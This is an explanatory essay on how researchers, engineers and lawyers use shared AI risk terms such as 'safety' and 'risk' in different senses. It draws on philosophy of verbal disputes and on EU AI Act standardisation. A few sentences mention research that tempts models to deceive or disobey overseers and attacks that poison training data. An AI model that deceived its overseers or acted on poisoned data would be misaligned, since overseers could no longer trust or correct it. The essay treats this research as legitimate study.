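# How one shared risk vocabulary can hide real disagreements about AI danger

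## The groups that share the words

Everyone who works on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) would agree that AI must be safe, but they would act on that in different ways. Suppose a hospital plans to install a chatbot that advises patients. An alignment researcher, whose field tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would want to know whether the underlying model ever deceives the people overseeing it. A security researcher would try to make it leak patient records. A fairness researcher would check whether some groups of patients get worse advice than others. A safety engineer would ask what the hospital wants the chatbot to do, then list the ways it could hurt someone while doing it. A lawyer would ask what the law requires of the hospital and the developer, and what a patient could do after bad advice.

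All five groups describe their work with the same few terms, including "risk", "safety", "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". These terms now appear in research papers, company policies, technical standards and statutes, often with different meanings. Some of the resulting arguments are probably just confusion about words, but others may be disagreements about facts, values or priorities that the shared vocabulary makes harder to see.

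### Five groups

The boundaries between the groups are rough, and many people belong to more than one. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warn in *Views on AI aren't binary* that opinions on open-source models or on the power of AI companies cut across the usual camps. Still, the groups do differ in their training and in how they use evidence.

Alignment researchers fear above all that a highly capable system will permanently escape human control or cause human extinction. Their field grew up largely outside universities. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that much of the work happens inside AI companies and at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Results often appear first on preprint servers or on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo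 Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Because the outcomes these researchers fear most have not happened, they have to rely on indirect evidence: theoretical arguments about how goal-directed systems behave, forecasts, and experiments that tempt current models to deceive or disobey. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, counts forecasting and prize competitions among the community's core practices. Transformer credits the forums with fast, detailed discussion, but warns that such a small circle can mistake groupthink for truth.

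Security researchers start by assuming an adversary. They study how someone could steal a model, poison its training data or smuggle in instructions that make it misbehave, and how attackers could use AI to attack other people's systems. They publish at security conferences such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the newer SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. They worry most about a capable attacker finding a way in that nobody checked, so they give a working attack more weight than a good average score. Many would leave the study of accidents to others. Lin, Sun and Shroff, for example, in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), reserve the word "safety" for avoiding unintended harm.

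Fairness researchers study how deployed systems affect people and who is harmed. Their main venues are two conferences that have run since 2018, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace the field to work on bias in data mining and to a ProPublica investigation of racial inequalities in software that courts used for pretrial detention. These researchers most fear injustice that automated decisions repeat at scale, with no recourse for the people affected. Their evidence includes error rates compared across groups, audits of systems in use and the testimony of those affected. The field also includes mathematical work on formal criteria of fairness, some of which cannot all hold at once, so choosing among them takes a value judgement. The field's vocabulary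 is distinctive too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that words such as "injustice" and "disparity" hardly occur in AI safety papers, while talk of catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks hardly occurs in AI ethics papers.

Safety engineers come to AI from aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. They list the hazards a system poses, estimate how severe and how likely each one is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of their knowledge is recorded in standards such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E, which *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) recommends as a base for AI. They dread accidents that a proper analysis would have foreseen, and they distrust assurances not backed by one. Their evidence is a documented argument tied to stated operating conditions.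 This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models because nobody has stated those conditions, and Khlaaf writes that evaluating the risk without them becomes "intractable". Researchers on self-driving cars and other autonomous machines have inherited much of this culture. Andrus and colleagues describe how these researchers pair mathematical guarantees with physical redundancy, as aerospace engineers do.

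Lawyers start from duties and rights. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) assesses legal risk by asking whether a system complies with the obligations that apply to it and whether its use damages fundamental rights. For lawyers, the bad outcome is a wrong that nobody has to answer for. Legal scholars publish in law reviews, though court decisions and regulators' guidance carry more weight. Their evidence is the text of the law, precedent, and company records. Numbers are of limited use. The EU's AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights together, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that health and safety look easier to quantify than a right such as human dignity.

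### How they came to share a vocabulary

Before 2023, these literatures were mostly separate. In 2021, Andrus and colleagues found three siloed subfields of AI research, each concerned with a different danger: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fair machine learning, and accidents for the people who build autonomous machines. AI safety had no independent conference. Because people in these subfields seldom read each other's work, they had little reason to agree on what their terms meant.

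Two of the groups then clashed over an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published in March 2023. The letter called on AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, other researchers objected that it gave speculative risks too much attention and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

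In November 2023 the British government brought officials, companies and researchers together at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "shared consensus" on AI's opportunities and risks. The text that countries agreed there, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), states that AI should be safe as well as "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", wording in which almost any of the groups could find a term it uses.

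In a London speech on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it is not "existential" for a senior when a faulty algorithm throws them off a healthcare plan. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Wang reads the speech as a challenge to the summit's focus on threats to humanity as a whole (Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*).

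Government institutes followed, including one inside the US Commerce Department that Harris announced in the London speech, according to Bloomberg News' *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023). *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong analysis of the field's funding, finds that government money, spent through about half a dozen national bodies, overtook philanthropy around 2023. Lawmakers had to write texts for everybody at once. Wang observes that "safety" in the US executive order on AI of October 2023 seems to cover civil rights, labour disruption, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors who train models.

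A handful of documents now do most to fix what the words mean:

- The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on AI, with duties that grow with the risk.
- The Code of Practice is the EU's voluntary code of 2025, which helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act.
- SB 53 is California's 2025 law on developers of the most capable models.
- The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
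- ISO standards come from the International Organization for Standardization; companies follow them by choice, or because a contract or regulator expects it.
- The NIST glossary is a collection of definitions of AI terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Who works with whom

People can share documents and still never work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. The two fields correspond roughly to alignment and fairness. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. Papers with only safety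 keywords counted as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They scored authors the same way and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, significantly more than with randomly shuffled labels. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

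The second figure is weaker than it sounds. It is based on authors, not papers, and the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the share was still 86.4%. So nearly all of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect the whole network, however it is divided. *What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller analysis of 200 papers, found a similar pattern within AI safety alone, where a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the network.

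The 83.1% is also hard to interpret. In the study, 51% of authors in the network are mixed. If more than four in five links join people who work exclusively in one field, as Roytburg and Miller write, the mixed half of the network takes part in fewer than one link in five. That seems unlikely, and they do not explain how they counted mixed authors. Another of their measures gives conflicting evidence. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, which suggests a gap. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors is only 15.0%, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

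A deeper limit is that the method assigns people to camps by the words they use, so it cannot tell whether two camps use the same word in different senses. "Loss of control", "interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, and "transparency" and "AI governance" are on the ethics list. A fairness researcher who writes about explainability therefore counts as closer to safety because of vocabulary alone. The only hint of differences in meaning comes from a test of the keywords. The safety list wrongly caught 41% of the papers it should have passed over and the ethics list 56%, and Roytburg and Miller suspect that researchers use the ethics terms in more varied ways than the surveys that supplied them. Co-authorship is also only one kind of contact, since people can read and cite each other without writing a paper together. Three of the five groups are mostly missing, because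 the language model had instructions to reject traditional cybersecurity and the twelve conferences include no venue for law or for safety engineering.

In the 3,555 papers on AI ethics and safety that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, 75% of those on ethics never mention safety, and 60% of those on safety never mention ethics. They class 95.4% of all the papers as disengaged from the other field. A language model did the scoring. Its agreement with the two researchers on engagement was modest at first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.68 after they had read its reasons and revised some of their own judgements. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but most papers clearly say little or nothing about the other field. Among the few that do engage, the two fields overlap most directly on value alignment, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "overloaded".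 Some of these papers use safety methods to examine whose values a system should embody. Others express doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target.

### A shared word and a shared definition

"Alignment" in those papers is a shared word, meaning that several groups use it, whether or not they mean the same thing by it. A shared definition is a single written meaning that several groups have adopted or must follow. Shared words and shared definitions can hide a dispute in different ways.

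Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that lets communities cooperate on a loose common understanding without agreeing on its precise meaning. That can be useful, but it also means that people can sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. Wang compares two American texts with the shared goal of safe AI. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addresses discrimination and other harms from ordinary use. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could meet either text's standard of safety without meeting the other's.

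Writing the meaning down removes that misunderstanding, but not necessarily the dispute. Harris proposes that AI safety covers threats to humanity as a whole as well as threats to individuals and communities. An alignment researcher and a fairness researcher could both accept this definition and know what the other meant by the term. They could still disagree about which threats are likelier, which are worse, and which an institute with a fixed budget should study first. An outsider who sees both names under the definition may assume they agree on priorities too. A narrower definition hides the dispute by excluding some harms. If a safety law counts only mass casualties and huge financial losses, a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is not a safety matter under that law, and anyone who thinks it should be has to make the case elsewhere.

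## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about the world

Two people who argue over whether a wrongful arrest is a safety matter may disagree about the arrest, or only about the word "safety". The difference matters because, as Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. But calling a dispute verbal can be an easy way to dismiss an opponent, so the diagnosis needs a test that both sides could accept.

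### Barring the word

William James gave a well-known example of a verbal dispute. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does in the sense that he is north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not in the sense of getting behind it. Once people distinguish the two senses, they have nothing left to disagree about.

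Most cases are harder, because people often cannot define the words they use. The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a method that does not need definitions, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Bar the contested word, along with its synonyms and close relatives.
2. Ask both sides to state, in the words that remain, something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute.
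3. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they cannot, it was verbal, unless they have run out of more basic words.

If the restatement contains another doubtful word, they bar that one too and try again.

One of Chalmers's examples is the argument over whether O. J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted of killing his ex-wife, was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", people can still disagree about whether he attacked her with a knife, so the dispute is not just verbal. But two astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit, and disagree about whether it is a planet, will struggle to say what they disagree about without the word "planet".

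The second step needs care, because any two people can find something to disagree about. Roughly, a remaining disagreement is part of the original one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to settle the original too. Chalmers adds that it must not do this just by settling what the word means. For example, the astronomers might disagree about whether science should respect tradition. Resolving that could settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by determining how to use the word "planet".

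Sometimes both sides define a term, but differently. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. Chalmers would call the two abilities "freedom 1" and "freedom 2" and ask what the philosophers still disagree about. They may disagree about which ability moral responsibility requires, which would be a real dispute. But if they agree about that, about the value of each ability and about everything else, they disagree only about which ability to call "freedom".

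Chalmers finds it hard to see what could depend on which of the two is *really* freedom, apart from how people use the word. A linguist could study that usage, and it matters for clear communication, but we wouldn't learn anything more about choice or responsibility from it.

In Chalmers's account, whether a sentence is a verbal matter depends on who is disputing it. "The man goes round the squirrel" is a verbal matter between people who agree on how the man and the squirrel moved, but not between people who disagree about whether there was a squirrel. The method therefore has to be applied to particular people, or at least to particular positions. Chalmers also points out that agreement can be verbal, since two people may accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. Barring the word is as useful in these cases as it is in an argument.

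### When there are no simpler words

Suppose a Kantian, who judges acts by moral duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by results, disagree about whether a lie was right. Without the word "right", they can still disagree about whether the speaker ought to have lied. If they give up "ought" too, they may agree on everything they can still say, including who lied, why, and what happened as a result.

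Chalmers thinks that dispute is substantive, even though it looks verbal. He calls this kind of dispute "bedrock" because the people in it have no more basic terms in which to state their disagreement. He thinks disputes about whether mice are conscious may be another example. Someone could know everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still wonder whether it has experiences.

Anyone could abuse this exception by declaring a favourite word bedrock, though Chalmers thinks such claims are rarely plausible. Two people who agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a car are arguing about the word "car". A better candidate is a word that is hard to analyse but keeps turning up when people analyse other words. Chalmers has no foolproof test, however, and philosophers disagree about the candidates. Some moral subjectivists hold that people who agree on all the non-moral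 facts can disagree only verbally about what is right. Many other philosophers, including some who deny that there are moral facts, would call the disagreement real. An argument that comes down to "ought" should therefore not count as verbal just because nobody can restate it without that word.

### When the word itself is worth fighting over

If a prize depends on whether the man goes round the squirrel, the meaning of "goes round" matters. Chalmers recognises that contracts and laws often make a word's meaning matter in this way. He also recognises that the meanings of words such as "torture" and "terrorism" matter, because people's attitudes to an act depend on what they call it. Disputes in these cases may be about the meaning of a word without being *merely* verbal.

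Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that disputes like these are widespread, and that people often conduct them without mentioning the meaning of the word. Suppose two cooks taste the same chili, and one says that it is spicy while the other says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but they are arguing over whether to add more spice, because cooks who have agreed to call a dish spicy tend to stop adding it.

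Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning a dispute about what a word ought to mean. They take another example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the 20th century. Everyone knew how fast the horse was and which races it had won. One side applied "athlete" to animals and the other did not, so each side's claim was true in its own sense of the word. Pointing this out would not have ended the argument, because people admire athletes and sometimes pay them, and the two sides disagreed about whether a horse should qualify for that kind of recognition.

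The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Two officials who know both definitions could still argue about whether waterboarding is torture, because the answer affects how a government may treat prisoners.

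Arguments about words are not always a matter of taste, because a meaning can suit one purpose better than another. A chef and a biologist may disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, but in a biology lesson the biologist's usage is better because it groups plants in a way that reflects how they are related.

This complicates the method of elimination. People in a dispute over usage may refuse to give up the word even though they understand each other perfectly. Plunkett and Sundell point out that a speaker on the radio or at a political rally is addressing many listeners who already have feelings about the word, and it is hard to win them over without using it. Giving it up is easier in a seminar, where people mainly want to find out what is at issue. A refusal to restate the argument without the word is therefore weak evidence of confusion. It helps to ask what depends on the answer,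 as Chalmers also recommends.

That second question often leads to a deeper disagreement, but Plunkett and Sundell warn against treating the question and the disagreement as the same. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy, but the argument is still about Subarus. Similarly, people may argue about what "athlete" should mean because they disagree about what animals deserve, and they could settle one question without the other.

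Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. People can disagree about values while meaning the same thing by every word, and they can haggle over the label for a spreadsheet column without any difference in values. Plunkett and Sundell could accept much of this, since they do not claim that every dispute about values is a negotiation over words. But the objection does mean that showing people are fighting over a word does not show what else, if anything, they disagree about.

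### Concepts that people never stop contesting

Disputes over some words never seem to end. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that this need not be a sign of confusion. He thought the proper use of concepts such as art, democracy and social justice "inevitably involves endless disputes".

He invented a sport a little like skittles to explain how that could happen. It has no points and no judges, and the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and others for height or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" and try to convert everyone else, and no rule could decide between the teams.

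Gallie set out five conditions. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and it must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must know that others use the word differently, and must defend its own use against theirs. Democracy fits these conditions well. Some people take it to mean above all that a majority can choose and remove its government. Others stress equal access to political office, or the active participation of citizens at every level.

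The main objection, which Gallie raised himself, is that there may be no single concept here to contest. Perhaps the fast bowlers and the accurate bowlers are playing two different games without noticing. If so, James's remedy would work, and they could stop arguing once they gave the games different names.

Gallie answered by adding two conditions. First, all sides must trace their use of the word to an original example whose authority they accept. In the sport, this would be an earlier team that everyone agrees played the game as it should be played. For democracy, it is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution. Second, it must be plausible that competition between the sides helps sustain or develop the original achievement.

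In *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, Evnine (2014) writes that critics such as Ernest Gellner and John Gray doubted that anyone could tell an essentially contested concept from a muddled one. Evnine thinks they neglected the original example. He compares disputes over such concepts to a quarrel over an inheritance. The Christian right and the Christian left in the United States both claim to be the true heirs of Jesus and the Bible. Neither could settle the matter by taking a new name, because that would mean giving up the claim.

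This defence works, though Evnine concedes that such contests are likely rather than inevitable, and that competition seldom does the tradition much good, given that rival Christians have burnt and tortured one another. The defence also covers fewer words than people usually call essentially contested, because it applies only where both sides claim the same inheritance. Where they do not, it is simpler to suppose that one word has two meanings.

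### Is a hiring system that discriminates an AI safety problem?

Suppose an employer uses AI software to decide whom to interview. Each year 10,000 qualified women and 10,000 equally qualified men apply. The software picks 2,000 of the men but only 1,400 of the women. A fairness researcher calls this an AI safety problem, because an AI system is harming people. An alignment researcher agrees that it is wrong and someone should fix it, but uses "AI safety" only for systems that might escape human control or kill large numbers of people.

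Now bar "safety", along with "safe", "unsafe" and "dangerous", which could easily take its place. At least five questions are left:

| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the software harm? | Factual and moral | Selection rates, and a view on what counts as harm |
| How badly? | Factual and moral | Data on lost work and pay, and a view on how much unequal treatment matters in itself |
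| How likely is the harm? | Factual | Tests on new applications and at other employers |
| Who should pay to fix it? | Moral and institutional | A judgement about responsibility, the sales contract and the law |
| Which agency should act? | Institutional | Each agency's legal powers, staff and budget |

Even the question of whom the software harms is partly moral. If it had treated women as it treated men, 600 more women would have had an interview. But all 10,000 women faced worse odds, including those who would have been turned down anyway. Whether the software wronged that last group too is a moral question that more data can't settle. If the researchers agree on every consequence and still disagree about whether unequal odds are wrong in themselves, they may have reached one of Chalmers's bedrock disputes.

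The likelihood seems easy to judge, since the harm is already happening. The harder factual question is what engineers can learn from this fault about other systems. Perhaps the software learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men, although nobody wanted it to. If studying that fault would help engineers prevent much worse ones in more capable systems, the alignment researcher might call it a safety problem after all. Otherwise, the two may still disagree about whether engineers should spend their time on a certain, limited harm or on an uncertain, far larger one.

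People may also argue over the word "safety" because it can affect which agency acts. Suppose the country has an equality regulator and an AI institute, and the law limits the institute to "AI safety". Anyone who wants the institute to act then has a reason to call the hiring software a safety problem. If parliament replaced the phrase with a list of harms, that reason would disappear, but people could still disagree about which agency would do the job better.

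Gallie's idea is less helpful here because it applies to disputes over a shared tradition. Andrus and colleagues found that research on AI safety and research on fairness developed separately, around different dangers. The two sides are in that kind of dispute only if both claim the same older tradition of safety.

Other pairs of people could have the same argument for different reasons, so the test can end in four ways:

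- The dispute is merely verbal if the two agree on all five questions and nothing depends on the label. Perhaps both want the employer to pay for repairs and the equality regulator to check them. They can each keep their own use of "safety" and get on with it.
- It is a dispute over usage if they agree about the software but something does depend on the label. Imagine a fund that pays only for "AI safety" work. One of them wants a broad meaning, so that the fund can pay for audits of hiring software. The other fears that a broad meaning would leave the fund without a clear purpose. Explaining their definitions to each other will not help, because they already understand them.
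- It is substantive if they mean the same thing by "safety" and still disagree. Both might apply the word to any serious harm to people, while only one of them thinks that losing an interview is serious.
- It is mixed if they use the word in different senses and also disagree about something else. The fairness researcher and the alignment researcher are probably in this position. They could agree tomorrow to use two separate terms, and they would still have to decide how engineers should spend their time.

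## Risk: harm to people, threats to an organisation, or the worst case

People often ask which risk is greater when choosing whether to prevent a certain, limited harm or an unlikely, enormous one. The groups that work on AI have at least four notions of risk, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders depending on which notion they use.

### Four notions of risk

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition comes from Guide 51, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards, and Article 3(2) of the AI Act follows it. "Combination" need not mean multiplication, although multiplying is common and gives the average harm expected per year.

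ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives belong to whoever is managing the risk, usually an organisation. An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, so an unexpectedly large profit counts too. An organisation's objectives may include protecting the public, but ISO 31000 does not specify what they should be.

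Many alignment researchers look first at the worst outcomes, even improbable ones. There is no standard definition of the worst case. One version compares systems by the worst thing each could do, ignoring outcomes below some minimum probability. A less strict version takes the average harm in the worst 1% of years. People who reason this way can still think probability matters. They argue that nobody can learn from an extinction and try again, and that probability estimates for unprecedented events are too unreliable to depend on.

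Lawyers add that some violations of rights are unacceptable whatever the benefits. The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, whose opening pages are reproduced in iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, calls a right absolute if nobody may limit it under any circumstances, even in a declared emergency. The ban on torture is the usual example. A right is qualified, as privacy is, if the law permits interference under certain conditions. Qualified rights leave room for weighing, but interference must have a legal basis and be proportionate, so an overall gain is not enough to justify it.

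### Two systems, four rankings

Suppose a welfare agency uses a tool that decides 500,000 benefit applications a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them. Suppose also that a general-purpose AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise does no harm. These numbers are invented, as are the sums of money below.

| Notion of risk | Benefits tool | Model | Which is the greater risk? |
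|---|---|---|---|
| Probability multiplied by severity | 10,000 wrong refusals a year | 100 deaths a year on average | The model, if one death is worse than 100 wrong refusals |
| Effect on the profits of a company that sells both | Loss of €20 million a year on average | Loss of €0.5 million a year on average | The tool, as long as the company pays for its mistakes |
| Worst case | Slightly more than 10,000 wrong refusals | A million deaths | The model, unless its disaster is too improbable to count |
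| Rights that nobody may trade away | Possible violations every year | Almost certainly none in any given year | The tool, unless a small chance of being killed is itself a violation |

In the first row, most people would probably put the model first, but new facts could change that. If one wrong refusal in 100 led to a death, perhaps because someone could no longer pay for heating or medicine, the tool would also cause 100 deaths a year. The other 9,900 wrong refusals would then put it ahead of the model. If most people won a quick appeal, the tool would do much less harm.

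Engineers often sort probability and severity into bands instead of multiplying them. Khlaaf, for instance, rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Bands are practical when nobody has exact figures, but they hide differences among the most severe outcomes. The US military's MIL-STD-882E puts any death in its highest severity class, so a model that could kill many people rates no worse than a machine with the same chance of killing one worker.

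The second row depends on who pays. Suppose the company sees an even chance each year that a court will order it to pay €40 million to people the tool wrongly refused. Its expected loss is €20 million a year. A disaster caused by the model would wipe out the company, which is worth €5 billion, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster adds an expected loss of €500,000. Since the company cannot lose more than it is worth, a disaster that killed a thousand people and bankrupted it would count the same as one that killed a million.

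Now suppose the company persuades the agency to sign a new contract and pay any compensation itself. The tool no longer threatens the company's profits, so the model becomes the greater risk for the company, even though the same number of people lose their benefits. A more conscientious company might make it an objective that nobody is wrongly refused. Its ranking would then look much like a safety engineer's, but only because it chose that objective.

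On the worst-case view, the model ranks first by a wide margin because it kills an average of 10,000 people a year in the worst 1% of years. The tool's worst years are much like its others. If its mistakes are independent of one another, it will hardly ever wrongly refuse more than 10,300 people in a year. Someone who leaves out anything less likely than 1 in 1,000 a year would ignore the model's disaster, while someone who sets no minimum probability would take it just as seriously at 1 in 10 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on a cut-off that is hard to justify precisely.

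For the last row, a lawyer would ask which right a wrong refusal violates. In the Limbuela case of 2005, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that denying support to destitute asylum seekers who were not allowed to work could be inhuman or degrading treatment, which human rights law bans absolutely. If some of the 10,000 refusals were that serious, the agency could not justify them by pointing to lower costs or to faster decisions for the other 490,000 applicants.

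The model is harder to judge in this way because it will probably never kill anyone. If exposing people to a small chance of death violates their rights, then the model is unacceptable, but so are cars and many medicines. If such exposure doesn't violate their rights, this notion gives no reason to act before the disaster happens. A lawyer can avoid both conclusions by asking whether the developer took reasonable precautions, but what is reasonable depends partly on the probability and severity of the harm.

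### A committee that gave up

Risk analysts struggled to define "risk" long before anyone applied the word to AI. The Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define it soon after the society's founding in 1980. Stan Kaplan, a pioneer of the field, recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that the committee worked for four years and then gave up. It advised authors to choose their own definitions, as long as they explained them clearly. Kaplan joked that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning.

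Kaplan did have his own definition. In 1981, he and John Garrick had proposed describing a risk by listing everything that could go wrong, how likely each scenario is, and what its consequences would be. They objected to multiplying probability by damage because the result makes an unlikely disaster look the same as a frequent small harm. An average of 100 deaths a year could mean 100 deaths every year or a million deaths once in 10,000 years. Their list would distinguish these cases, though it would not settle which is worse.

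The Society's later glossary has no single definition of risk either. It gives several definitions in words, such as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, and lists ways of measuring risk separately. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, which the glossary lists as one of the measures. Separating definitions from measures lets analysts agree that the benefits tool and the model both carry risk, and then argue openly about which measure to use.

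That works for researchers, who can explain their terms in each paper. It helps a company with a legal duty to reduce risk less, because the company needs to know what it has to reduce. Even so, EU and US officials left "risk" undefined in a joint glossary of AI terms.

### Why the EU wanted a different definition from ISO's

The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include tools that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. André, a Commission official, describes the law in *Standardisation work in support of AI Act* as product safety legislation with a layer of fundamental rights, and lists the definition of "risk" among the elements negotiators added to the Commission's original proposal.

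The Act sets general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU has long regulated ordinary products this way. Once the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then have to prove that the company does not comply. A definition in such a standard can therefore determine what a company has to check before it sells a product.

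In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. Their joint committee, JTC 21, could have saved time by adopting international standards from ISO and the IEC. But that same month, researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, reported that those standards only partly covered the planned law (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*).

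The JRC's 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It describes "fundamental differences" between managing these two kinds of risk. The company with the new contract, for example, has reduced its risk in ISO 31000's sense without doing anything for the applicants.

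The brief also describes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, but says that European standards could refer to some of its clauses. That remark is about quality management, not directly about the definition of risk. According to a disclaimer, the brief's views are those of its seven authors, not the Commission. The European Commission has since written, similarly, that the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The standard may still serve its own purpose well. Khlaaf had already warned in March 2023 that people confuse frameworks like 42001, which help an organisation manage all its risks, with assessments of the risks of a particular system.

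ISO 31000's definition of risk can cover everything the Act protects if a company's objectives include obeying the law and respecting rights. But people's protection then depends on which objectives the company adopts. A law could make those objectives compulsory, in which case the protection would come from the law's list of objectives rather than from the definition.

JTC 21 decided to write its own risk management standard rather than develop one jointly with ISO and the IEC. It did so because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. By then the committee had adopted ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document on AI risk management, as a European standard. But guidance alone cannot give a company the legal presumption, as the JRC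 brief points out.

A new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), requires the committee's standard to use "risk" in the same sense as the Act. It also forbids definitions that contradict the Act, and allows the committee to build on international standards only if their definitions are consistent with the Act.

### What the draft counts as harm

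The draft standard prEN 18228 considerably changes Guide 51's definition of "harm". Guide 51 defines harm as injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property or the environment only when this can lead to injury or to such interference.

Interference can occur without any loss. In the draft's example, someone who reads another person's private information without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if nothing else follows. If the benefits tool read medical records unlawfully, it could harm all 500,000 applicants, including those it paid in full. The severity of that harm would be hard to quantify, and the draft does not require a number.

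The draft counts interference with rights as harm, which brings the lawyers' concern into the engineers' formula. The fit is awkward because probability and severity come in degrees, while an absolute right is supposed to hold under all circumstances. The definition of risk does not settle what chance of violating such a right a company may accept. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any levels. It defines acceptable risk as what is accepted in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A company must therefore count harm to others, but it has a large say in how much of that harm is acceptable.

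The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, observes that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have to make technical decisions and also "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect safety and rights. In late November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make sure that both bodies work transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

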